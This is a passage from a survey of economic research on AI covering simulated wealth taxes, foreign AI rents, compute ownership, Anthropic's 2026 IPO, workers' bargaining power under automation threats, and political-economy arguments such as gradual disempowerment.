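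In Carvalho and Di Guilmi's agent-based model, job losses can destabilize the economy, and a shift of income towards profits worsens the harm from inequality. They also find that the success of redistributive policies depends strongly on how people behave and how institutions work.

Carvalho and Di Guilmi's model can produce a slump because they choose parameters that leave firms with spare capacity, so output rises and falls with spending. The accounts would also balance in a model that keeps output at its potential and assumes that firms invest whatever people save, but that model could not produce a slump.

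### Two thousand households with unequal returns

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig 2026), the most detailed agent-based study of AI, wealth and taxes so far, rules out slumps in this way. The model follows 2,000 households for 600 periods, effectively years, as the share of tasks done by capital rises from 50 to about 95 percent. Capital and labour are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.6. Households spend 85 percent of their labour income, 35 percent of their capital income and 3 percent of the value of their shares.

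Wealth becomes concentrated because some households earn higher returns than others for many years. In the main version, the standard deviation of returns across households is 5 percentage points, a figure Wossnig takes from estimates of actual returns, and 92 percent of a household's advantage carries over to the next year. A household that starts 5 points above the average therefore gains an extra 5 points in the first year, 4.6 in the second and 4.2 in the third, eventually totaling about 62. Without persistence, it would gain only the first 5. Each year about 2 percent of households die and poorer newcomers replace them, which limits the largest fortunes much as the dissipation shocks do in *Uneven Growth*.

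| Standard deviation of returns | Wealth Gini | Share of richest 1% | Share of richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The main version produces a realistic Pareto tail, with an exponent of about 1.5, but less inequality than in the United States, where the Gini coefficient is 0.83.

Unequal returns affect these results more than automation does. Because households start with a Gini coefficient of about 0.6, the coefficient hardly changes in the main version, even as machines take over nearly all tasks. Wossnig also reports that deeper automation produces more inequality, and faster, but only in simulations that tie the concentration of wealth directly to the capital share. In *Uneven Growth*, that link results from how households save.

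The distribution of wealth among households has almost no effect on the economy. All households spend the same fractions of each kind of income, so moving shares from a rich household to a poor one barely changes total consumption or investment, as in Caselli and Ventura's model. The only divisions that affect these totals are those of income between wages and profits, and of ownership among residents, the state and foreigners.

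### Why a small wealth tax seems so powerful

With no government, the Gini coefficient ends at about 0.63. An income tax that pays for a universal basic income lowers it only to 0.58. A wealth tax of 1 percent a year lowers it to 0.19, and a 2 percent tax to 0.15. Higher rates don't lower it further, and it is about 0.17 at both 3 and 5 percent.

These figures describe the last few decades of a 600-year simulation, so they reflect centuries of taxation. Competition also pushes the average return on ordinary capital towards zero in the automated economy. A 1 percent tax may then take more than an average investor earns, which helps explain its large effect. The tax would have a smaller effect if capital still earned 5 percent.

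The simulation also makes the tax look better than it would in practice by having households pay with shares, which they hand to the state at book value (the amount originally invested in the company minus depreciation). In reality, many owners would have to sell shares at the same time to raise cash, which could push down prices and make companies harder to finance. For this reason, Wossnig calls the size of the effect an upper bound.

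The model lets people avoid only a little of the tax. It sets the taxable part of wealth at (1 − tax rate)^0.75, so a 2 percent tax shrinks it by 1.5 percent. About another 2 percent of household wealth moves abroad for each percentage point of tax. Wossnig tracks who owns the wealth held abroad and finds that it hardly changes the Gini coefficient.

The low coefficient also describes only the wealth that households still own. Governments that collect enough tax spend their surpluses on shares and eventually own most of the capital, which is part of the reason household wealth becomes nearly equal. Whether people benefit equally depends on how the government uses its dividends.

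In Wossnig's simulation, governments that promise a basic income but tax too little end up with debts of about 420 times yearly output per person. That number means little because no lender in the model ever refuses to lend. Inequality at the end of the simulation is also higher when a wealth tax starts later. Wossnig takes this as evidence that delay makes inequality harder to reverse, but a later tax has also had less time to work.

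Wossnig ran the wealth-tax scenario about 1,150 times with random values for eight parameters to find out which assumptions matter most. Differences in returns account for about 61 percent of the variation in the Gini coefficient and the persistence of those differences for 24 percent, counting interactions with other parameters. The government's wealth depends almost entirely on the elasticity of substitution. But every run keeps the rules that shares change hands at book value and that firms can always sell what they produce.

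### When the AI company is abroad

In a second version, robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI computers do so in cognitive jobs. AI computers lose 18 percent of their value each year, compared with 5 percent for robots. The owner of the AI model also collects an AI rent, which is income above the competitive cost of the compute and labour used. Wossnig sets this rent at a quarter of the output of the cognitive half of the economy, or about 13 percent of total output.

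If the owner is a foreign company, the rent leaves the country as a licence fee. Firms can deduct the fee from their taxable profits, and competition removes nearly all other profit in the long run, so an ordinary corporate tax raises almost nothing. The table compares taxes that a country such as Britain might use instead.

| Policy | Revenue, share of output | Government wealth, years of output | Wealth Gini | Share of capital owned by foreigners |
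|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0% | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5% | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7% | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2% | 3.2 | 0.531 | 48% |

The ranking follows mostly from how Wossnig defines each tax. A robot tax cannot collect anything from the licence fee, which is worth 13 percent of output, while a 30 percent tax on the fee raises about 4 percent of output. To raise 3.7 percent of output at a rate of 10 percent, the levy on AI revenue must apply to income worth 37 percent of output, almost three times the fee. Nearly two thirds of the money therefore comes from other AI income, most of which only covers the cost of the computers.

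These taxes may reduce the use of AI. When Wossnig lets the owner respond to the taxes by offering less AI, output falls to 78 percent of its untaxed level. Revenue still rises with each increase in the tax rate up to 40 percent. However, the model caps the damage in each period to keep the long-run loss believable, so this is weak evidence that higher rates would keep raising revenue.

The levy and the tax on the fee both apply to income from domestic customers, so the company can reduce what it owes by recording that income in another country, but not by moving its computers there. If recording income abroad is easier, revenue under a combination of taxes falls from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreign ownership rises from 34 to 48 percent. A 30 percent tax on the fee would also exceed the limits in most tax treaties, and foreign governments might retaliate against either tax.

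### Why foreigners end up with most of the capital

Without a tax on the rent, the foreign owner ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. This result follows from stock-flow consistency and a missing market. Money that a country pays to foreigners must eventually return to buy either its goods or its assets. The main version of the model has no foreign trade in goods, so the AI company can only buy shares.

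When Wossnig adds trade and the company spends the whole rent on goods, the company ends up owning none of the capital. The country is no better off, because it invests less at home and its output falls to between 70 and 75 percent of the earlier level. Wossnig suggests, based on data on foreign investment, that companies would take out about half of the rent this way, so the 70 percent figure is an extreme case.

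The result also depends on the rent. In the first version of the model, which has no rent, foreigners start with 60 percent of the capital. Their share falls below 5 percent within 170 years even without a special tax, because residents and the government do most of the saving. A 50 percent tax on foreigners' profits shortens this to 113 years.

Wossnig presents a rent of 13 percent of output as a cautious assumption. If AI companies gained more power over prices, the rent could double to about a quarter of output and foreign ownership could reach 82 percent. If robots also depended on foreign software that earned a similar rent, foreigners could come to own nearly everything. Competition from free models that anyone can download could eliminate the rent, which would prevent the loss of ownership but leave the government no rent to tax. Leading AI companies have so far made losses, so a large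 and lasting rent is still a forecast.

In the AI company's home country, the rent stays in the economy and goes to shareholders, which raises the Gini coefficient from 0.54 to 0.60 and the share of the richest tenth from 44 to 47 percent. A 5 percent wealth tax roughly cancels the increase in the Gini coefficient. The share owned by the richest 1 percent stays at about 17 percent because the model pays the rent to all shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Their share would rise if a few founders and early investors owned the AI company.

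### Unemployment without a fall in sales

In the version with an AI rent, labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent if automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 percent if it creates many. Wossnig then converts part of the lost work into unemployment. With a moderate conversion rate and many new tasks, between 10 and 20 percent of workers have no job. Changing only the conversion rate within its plausible range moves unemployment by more than 20 percentage points, and there is little evidence on what the rate actually is.

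These job losses do not affect production, because the model calculates output and total wages first, then divides the same wages among fewer people and pays benefits to the rest. Firms can still sell everything they make, even with a fifth of workers unemployed. Under Caiani and colleagues' rules, households that lost their wages would buy less, and firms would then lower their sales forecasts and lay off more people.

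## Does it matter who owns the compute and the AI companies?

Most of the models described so far treat an AI computer like any other machine. A household with $10,000 of chips earns the same return as one with $10,000 of lorries, so only the total value of its wealth matters. In Wossnig's simulation, however, the owner of the AI model collects a rent on top of the ordinary return. Owning compute or AI companies matters separately from owning capital in general only if such a rent exists and lasts.

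### When compute earns more than other capital

Suppose an AI server costs $100,000, interest is 5 percent and the server loses 30 percent of its value in a year. In a competitive market it leases for $35,000 a year, which gives its owner the ordinary return. If demand jumps and customers bid the lease price up to $60,000, the owner earns an economic rent of $25,000. If anyone can build more servers, the extra supply pushes the lease price back down to $35,000. The economic rent lasts if factories cannot make enough chips, power grids cannot supply enough energy, or nobody can match the AI model that runs on the servers.

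A fixed stock of chips need not earn a lasting rent, as Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows by comparing two kinds of scarcity. In one version of the model, firms combine chips K with other resources Z to produce AI services:

X = A × K^η × Z^(1−η)

Chip owners receive a fraction η of what customers spend on AI services. If customers want a fixed amount of these services, better technology (a higher A) reduces the other resources needed and the total cost. With η = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts spending, and therefore the rent on chips, to a quarter of its previous level.

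In the other version, the chips set a hard limit on how much AI can produce. Customers want more than that, so they bid up the price until demand matches capacity, and the chips' owners keep the difference between price and cost as rent. In Song's simulations, total rent falls from 64 to almost nothing in the first version and rises from 446 to 607 in the second. By the end of the second version, owning an extra 10 percent of all compute gives a household about 3 percent more of the supply of scarce goods, such as well-located land. In the first version, it gives the household no more of them.

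These numbers come from hypothetical economies, and the rent on chips vanishes only if demand stops growing. If customers spend more in total on AI as it gets cheaper, the rent rises even in the first version.

Companies are adding compute quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud and technology companies invested $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and were on course for $770 billion over the year. Such investment should eventually compete away any rent on compute, but it may not keep up with demand. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total. Once the leading developers use most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as total production does.

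In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) distinguish between owning the hardware and owning the AI. Their production function has three inputs: human cognitive work, AI software, and physical capital, which includes computers and robots. Software can be copied almost instantly onto any available hardware, so once AI can do all cognitive work, hardware limits output and its share of income rises towards 100 percent. In the long run, this favours the owners of computers and robots over the owners of AI models. The paper does not specify how firms compete, so its framework does not show whether hardware earns a rent or just the ordinary return on a very large stock of hardware.

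### One capital share, several distributions

In a simple example, an economy has 100 households and an output of 100. Wages are 60, split equally among the households. Capital income is 40, of which 30 is the ordinary return and 10 is AI rent. The richest household owns 35 percent of ordinary capital, which is about the share of household wealth owned by the richest 1 percent of Americans. The other 99 households own equal shares of the rest.

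| Who owns the AI rent | Income of the richest household | Income of each other household |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 11.2 | 0.90 |
| The owners of ordinary capital, in proportion | 14.6 | 0.86 |
| The richest household alone | 21.1 | 0.80 |

The capital share is 40 percent in every row, but the richest household's income almost doubles between the first row and the last. Forecasting the capital share is therefore not enough to predict how unequal incomes will be.

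The effect of spreading ownership also depends on what else people own. In Song's example with 200 people, if those with the most purchasing power also own the most land, dividing land equally lowers the Gini coefficient for access to scarce goods from 0.23 to 0.12. If they own the least land, the two inequalities cancel out at first, and the same reform raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.12. Growiec and colleagues expect the first pattern for AI. They think ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of physical capital, and that largely the same people own both.

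When someone buys an asset also matters, because its price includes the rents investors expect. If investors come to expect an asset to earn a rent of $10 a year forever, and the interest rate is 5 percent, its price rises by $200. That gain goes to whoever already owned the asset. Anyone who buys it later earns only the ordinary 5 percent.

### Saving to win a share of AI labour

People who foresee such a gain may try to position themselves in advance. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that expect AI to replace all human labour at some unknown date. A fixed amount of AI labour then takes over, and each household permanently receives the wages of a share of it. The share is proportional to

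(k/K)^φ

where k is the household's capital when AI arrives, K is the average household's capital, and φ measures how strongly wealth affects the allocation. If one of two households is three times as rich as the other, it gets half of the AI labour when φ is 0, 75 percent when φ is 1 and 90 percent when φ is 2.

This changes the saving condition. In the standard model, a household weighs a unit of consumption now against the return on investing it. Here the investment also brings a chance of more AI labour:

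c₁^(−σ) = expected value of [(1 + r) × c₂^(−σ)] / (1 + ρ) + p × (φ/k) × V

The first term on the right is the usual one. In the second, p is the probability that AI arrives next year and V is the value to the household, measured in utility, of all future wages from its AI labour.

The second term can be large even when p is small. With Maresca's parameters, capital is initially worth nearly seven years of output. If consumption grows in line with wages, the future wages of AI labour are worth about 63 years of output. When φ is 1, a household with 1 percent more capital receives 1 percent more AI labour, so each extra unit of capital brings AI labour worth about nine units of capital. A 1 percent chance that AI arrives next year therefore adds about 9 percentage points to the return on saving.

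Only capital counts in the allocation, so households that lend their money instead give up this advantage and demand more interest, which pushes interest rates above the return that firms pay on capital. The table shows interest rates in the first year, using forecasts of AI's arrival from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. Both forecasts predate the paper's publication in February 2025.

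| Effect of wealth on the allocation | One-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (φ = 0) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Proportional (φ = 1) | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Stronger (φ = 2) | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| Strongest (φ = 4) | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Before AI arrives, the one-year interest rate under proportional allocation follows the forecasts of when it will arrive. The Metaculus forecast puts more weight on the near future, so the rate spikes within five years and then declines. With Cotra's forecasts, the rate climbs more gradually and later falls a little. Once AI arrives, growth of 30 percent a year lifts interest rates above 30 percent whether or not households competed beforehand.

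A model with one household misses this competition because that household always owns all the capital, so saving more cannot increase its share. The result does not depend on inequality, though. Maresca's households all start with the same wealth and save the same amount. Each saves more to increase its share, taking the others' saving as given, but because they all do this, they give up consumption and no household's share rises. When φ = 0, the model gives the same results as a representative-agent model.

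The predicted response is implausibly strong. Households initially save about 80 percent of output, whereas without competition they run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. Maresca calls these saving rates extreme and adds that most households probably do not share the forecasters' expectations.

The extra incentive to save also depends mostly on the allocation rule. A unit of capital brings nine units' worth of AI labour only because nobody can build more AI labour or buy it at its full value. If households could buy it in a competitive market, a dollar would buy a dollar's worth and the extra incentive would disappear. Maresca leaves open whether markets or politics would favour the rich, and suggests future research on a version of the model in which people can accumulate AI labour.

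### Market power and a citizens' fund

AI companies, or the firms that use AI, can also earn a rent by charging more than their costs. Profits are about 9 percent of sales when the markup over cost is 10 percent, and 20 percent of sales when it is 25 percent. If wages are 60 percent of costs, raising the markup from 10 to 25 percent lowers the labour share from about 55 to 48 percent without any further automation. *Market power, growth, and wealth inequality* (Impullitti and Rendahl, 2025) links higher markups to greater wealth inequality in the United States, although its model is not about AI.

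Scavino Alfaro (2025), in *Automation, market power, and the citizen dividend*, adds markups to a HANK model of automation. Households face uninsured risks, have limited access to cash and find it hard to change occupation. Antitrust enforcement can reduce markups, but it uses resources. A citizens' wealth fund collects part of the rents from automation and market power and uses them to pay for basic goods and a cash dividend. The fund can pay out only what it can afford, and the model caps how much of the country's company shares the public can own.

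The model predicts the direction of changes in the labour share and inequality, but not their size. These predictions are theoretical, and the empirical work is left for later. A government cannot use the model to estimate how large a dividend to expect or how far inequality would fall.

Antitrust and the fund also partly work against each other, because lower markups reduce the profits the fund receives. If the fund owns a quarter of all firms, its share of pure profits is 5 percent of output with a 25 percent markup, but only 2.3 percent with a 10 percent markup. Lower markups also reduce prices and raise real wages, so a smaller dividend doesn't necessarily leave people worse off.

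Market power matters even more to a country that imports its AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models AI as an imported input whose fees go abroad, like the licence fee in Wossnig's simulation. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who earned 100 with AI that costs 20 to run. If the seller charges 90, the country as a whole gains only if the worker can produce more than 90 in another job. If competition brings the price down to 20, that threshold falls to 20.

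### Which models track compute?

In many models, "AI" or "machines" is just another name for ordinary capital. The table compares how several of these models represent compute and its owners.

| Model | How compute enters | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|
| *Uneven Growth* and the IMF simulation | As ordinary capital | The same people who own other capital |
| Bayraktar | As ordinary capital | Households, through a single claim on all capital |
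| Restrepo | As a separate input | Not specified |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | AI hardware is a separate kind of capital | Entrepreneurs, who also own all other capital |
| Growiec and colleagues | Computers are part of physical capital, while AI software is separate | Separate distributions for physical capital and AI |
| Maresca | No compute, only a fixed amount of AI labour | Households, according to their wealth when AI arrives |
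| Wossnig | AI computers are a separate kind of capital, and the AI model earns a rent | Residents, the state or foreigners |
| Song | As a separate input that may or may not earn a rent | Each household owns its own share |

Restrepo's model can show how growth in compute affects wages, but not who becomes rich from it. Only the last four models can separate AI income from other capital income, and none of them uses data on who owns AI today.

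### Who controls the compute?

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself. The estimates rely on company disclosures and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that they omit smuggled chips and sometimes assign a data centre to one company when outside investors own part of it.

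Companies that develop AI often don't own the computers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

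Concentration among companies differs from concentration among people. If one company owned all the compute and every household owned an equal part of that company, households would share the income equally. All the income would go to one family if that family owned every company, even with a thousand companies competing. The number of companies helps determine whether compute earns a rent, and the distribution of shares determines who receives it. The five large owners are publicly traded, so their profits go to shareholders, and wealthy households own most of the shares held by Americans.

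### What Anthropic's public offering shows

Trammell and Patel argue that large investors earn higher returns partly because they can buy into private companies that are closed to most people. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was such a company until it went public in November 2026.

The largest outside gains from Anthropic's IPO went to two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Together they had invested about $51 billion, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the offering price. Fortune also reported that the investment firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into a stake worth $7 billion.

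Most people could not have bought Anthropic shares directly at those early prices. But Amazon and Google are public companies, so anyone who owned their shares, including through a pension or an index fund, already had a small indirect stake in Anthropic. Private investors therefore did not keep all the early returns, although an indirect stake gave savers far less exposure than an early investment in Anthropic would have.

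Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic in other ways. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much compute it uses. Cloud companies also keep a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through them, and these sales made up about 44 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If AI earns a large rent, owners of compute may therefore capture much of it before Anthropic's shareholders receive anything.

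Owning the shares does not bring control either. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, a registration document for the offering, a company organized by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters through a share with no right to profits. A separate trust, which also has no right to profits, elects most of the board. A model that tracks only who receives AI income would leave out both the founders' company and the trust.

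Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the public offering at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. Chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Based on Lichtenberg's figures for Amazon's stake, the public offering covered about 8.5 percent of the company's shares.

Anthropic had considered reserving up to 20 percent of its initial public offering for individuals, according to Dina's *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (2026). Individuals reportedly received about 15 percent (*Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, Yicai, 2026). That is worth about $14 billion, or roughly 1 percent of the company. Pension and mutual funds can also buy shares on behalf of ordinary savers, so individuals' direct purchases understate how many people have a stake.

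Investors who received shares at $83 gained immediately. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*, cites an estimate that Anthropic could have raised roughly $20 billion more, given how far the price rose on the first day. If individuals received 15 percent of the shares, their part of this gain was at most about $3 billion.

Anyone with enough savings can now buy the shares, but the price already reflects the profits investors expect. The offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Without any growth, the company would need profits of $105 billion a year for shareholders to earn 7 percent a year at that valuation. New buyers will earn more than the usual return for the risk only if the company does better than the market expects.

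Even at a fair price, shares in AI companies could partly insure workers against AI, since the shares might rise in value if AI replaced more labour than expected. But workers need savings to buy them.

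## What happens to bargaining power when workers can be replaced?

Most people own few shares, so they live mainly on what they can get from employers and governments. How much they get depends partly on how well those employers and governments could manage without them. AI can therefore lower people's incomes by making them easier to replace, even before it replaces anyone.

### A machine that nobody uses

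When a worker and a firm bargain over pay, each has an outside option, which is what they would get if the talks failed. In the standard model, called Nash bargaining, each side receives its outside option plus a share of whatever is left:

wage = worker's option + b × (output − worker's option − firm's option)

Here b is the worker's share of the surplus. Suppose a worker produces 100 and could earn 40 elsewhere, while the firm would earn nothing without the worker. The surplus is 60, and if b is 0.5, the wage is 70.

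Now suppose a machine that costs 60 could produce the same 100. The firm's outside option becomes a profit of 40, so the surplus shrinks to 20 and the wage falls to 50. The firm keeps the worker because the worker is cheaper than the machine. Output is unchanged, but the owners receive 50 instead of 30, so the capital share rises without any automation.

In a competitive labour market, many employers would offer the worker the same wage, so a machine that cost more than this wage would not affect it. In the competitive task-based models, wages change only when firms actually give tasks to machines.

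The threat of replacement lowers wages most for workers with the most bargaining power. If b is 0.75, the machine lowers the wage from 85 to 55. If b is 0.25, the wage falls only from 55 to 45. AI can also worsen the worker's alternatives. If pay elsewhere drops from 40 to 20 and b is 0.5, the wage falls further, from 50 to 40.

Wealth helps a worker hold out for more, because someone with other income needs the job less. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, then without the machine, a worker with no other income earns about 66, and one who also receives 100 from investments earns about 69 from the job. With the machine available, both earn about 50.

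### The threat of automation over the business cycle

In *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, Leduc and Liu (2023) build the threat of automation into a model of the American economy. Each quarter, a firm with an unfilled position learns how much automating it would cost. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a machine and withdraws the position. Otherwise it looks for a worker. The option to automate makes an unfilled position more valuable to the firm, so it can offer lower pay.

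Workers usually gain bargaining power in a boom, when firms compete to hire them. But a boom also makes automation more profitable, so firms can more credibly threaten to replace workers, which holds down wages. Firms then keep more of the gain from each new worker, so they advertise more jobs. The threat of automation can therefore reduce both wages and unemployment.

Leduc and Liu fit the model to American data from 1985 to 2018. When they hold the probability of automation constant, the ratio of vacancies to unemployed workers fluctuates 31 percent less, and 36 percent less relative to wages. This effect requires few machines, since the model's parameters imply that firms automate about one position for every 25 workers they hire.

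This comparison removes the fluctuations in the threat but keeps its average level, so it does not show how much the threat lowers wages in the long run. In an earlier article, *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (2019), Leduc and Liu concluded that automation had contributed substantially to the fall in the labour share, partly by weakening workers' bargaining power. They also cited research that found that declining unions and more powerful shareholders mattered more than technology.

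In Leduc and Liu's model, all wages and profits go to one representative household, so the threat of replacement can lower the labour share even without differences between people. When they divide workers by skill, the threat lowers the pay of low-skilled workers and widens the pay gap between them and high-skilled workers.

Direct evidence on wages is limited. Leduc and Liu find that when computers became cheaper, real wages in industries with more automatable work fell relative to those in other industries. The estimated effect is small and only weakly significant, and it could partly reflect actual automation rather than the threat of it. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud 2019) finds that the threat of automation lowers American wages even where firms have not adopted the technology. It also finds a larger effect where unions are stronger, as the bargaining formula predicts,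 because unionized workers have more to lose.

Evidence from Germany suggests the opposite about unions. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, estimates that workers at an average German manufacturer receive 79 cents of each extra euro they produce. Exposure to robots increased employers' power over workers in routine jobs in parts of East Germany where unions were weak. Strong unions may win higher pay, which the threat of automation can erode, but they may also be better at resisting that threat.

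### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer's wish to motivate staff. Economists call the difference a worker rent. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) add these rents to a task-based model and show that the rents encourage firms to automate the wrong jobs.

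Suppose a job pays 27 an hour and the worker could earn and produce 20 elsewhere. A machine can do the job for 25. The firm saves 2 by installing it, but the worker loses 7, so together they are 5 worse off, because the machine costs 25 and frees up a worker who produces only 20 in the next job. If the machine cost 15, the firm would save 12 and the worker would still lose 7, for an overall gain of 5.

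In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, if other workers do not compete for the same tasks, the change in a group's average wage is approximately

(growth in output)/λ − δ/λ − (R − 1) × δ

Here δ is the share of the group's work that firms automate, λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and R is the ratio of rents in automated jobs to the group's average. The first two terms also appear in competitive models. The third is the extra wage loss when workers move to jobs with lower rents. If λ is 0.5, R is 1.35 and output does not change, automating 10 percent of a group's work lowers its average wage by about 20 percent through lower demand for its labour and another 3.5 percent through lost rents.

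To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo divide American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They estimate how much routine work each group lost to automation between 1980 and 2016, based on the use of robots, software and specialized machinery in 49 industries. For every 10 percentage points of lost tasks, a group's average wage fell by about 19 percent relative to other groups.

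Wage changes within each group suggest how much of this was lost rent. If the best-paid jobs contain the largest rents and firms target those jobs for automation, wages should fall most in the upper part of a group's wage distribution. In an estimate with fewer controls, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of tasks lost reduced wages by roughly 16 percent between the 5th and 40th percentiles and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th. Wages at the very top fell by about as much as those at the bottom, which fits the model if firms cannot automate some of the best jobs.

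Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automated jobs had paid workers about 35 percent more than they could earn elsewhere, a premium known as a rent. Unpleasant working conditions explain little of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, including 10 percentage points from lost rents. They estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent, but that the loss of high-rent jobs offset 60 to 90 percent of this gain.

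In the model, little of the gain remained because lost rents were nearly as large as the cost saving. If automation cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, it saves 1.35 × 0.30 = 0.405 for each unit of average pay in the automated work. The lost rent is 0.35, or 86 percent of the saving. If AI cut costs by 60 percent, the same lost rent would cancel only 43 percent of the saving, so the historical figure is a poor guide to a technology that saves much more.

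The outcome also depends on whether wages can fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed, so only actual automation removes them. But in the example, the worker and the firm would both prefer any wage between 20 and 25 to the machine. If they agreed on 22.5, the worker would lose 4.5 instead of 7 and the firm would not install the machine. The threat of automation therefore moves income to owners without wasting resources when pay is flexible, but rigid pay can lead firms to replace workers with machines that cost society more than they save.

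### Why elites share

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed a theory of political bargaining in the 2000s in which a rich elite controls the state and the poor majority can threaten to revolt. The elite agrees to redistribute income if it would lose more from a revolt. But the threat is temporary, so the majority has little reason to trust a promise that the elite could break once the threat has passed. Extending the right to vote makes the promise more credible, because it lets the majority set taxes itself. The elite may later overturn democracy if it would lose less from a coup than from redistribution.

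Automation directly weakens some of the majority's threats. Owners will concede a great deal to avoid a strike that would stop production worth 80 out of 100. If machines can produce 95 without workers, a strike can stop at most 5. Refusing to pay taxes also becomes a weaker threat as wages fall. At a tax rate of 30 percent, workers can withhold 18 from the state when wages are 60, but only 1.5 when wages are 5.

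The effect on revolts is less obvious. Suppose output is 100 and a revolt would destroy half of it. The majority gets the remaining 50 if the revolt succeeds and nothing if it fails. The table shows how much the elite must offer to prevent a revolt.

| Situation | Majority's income | Chance of a successful revolt | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 90% | 5 |
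| Machines do most work | 5 | 90% | 40 |
| Machines also do most policing and fighting | 5 | 10% | 0 |

If AI automates only work, the elite offers people more to prevent a revolt, because people with low incomes have less to lose from one. The offer falls to zero only when AI also protects the elite. Control of the army and police may therefore matter more than the labour share. The location of the machines also matters, since people would gain little from a revolt if the machines were in another country.

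*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the welfare state. Carvalho argues that advanced economies built welfare states to head off socialist revolution after industrialization. Once AI and robots can supply both production and military power, elites would have no reason to support a basic income and might dismantle public education. AI companies could also strike against governments by cutting off a country's access to essential systems. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

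### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of economies and states without any AI system trying to seize power. People influence these institutions explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because the institutions need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence may matter more.

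AI could make states need their citizens less in three ways. If tax revenue came from AI profits, governments would have less reason to educate people or keep them productive. Automated security forces would not refuse orders, and could detect and stop protests early. AI could also draft and interpret laws, which might become too complicated for people to challenge. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what governments do.

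If people lose influence in one area, they could find it harder to keep it in others. Companies that gain from replacing workers could spend some of their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which would help them replace more workers. Companies and countries that held back would be at a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, from an extreme one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food.

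The main real-world parallel is the rentier state, which gets its money from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this parallel to argue that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. The paper claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries. Those two are better evidence that a state can give its citizens money without giving them much political power.

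The Intelligence Curse, a website that develops the rentier-state argument, also lists Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that resource income need not destroy established institutions. But Norway is only a partial test, because its government still depends on citizens to do most of the country's work and serve in its army and police.

### Votes, ownership and resistance

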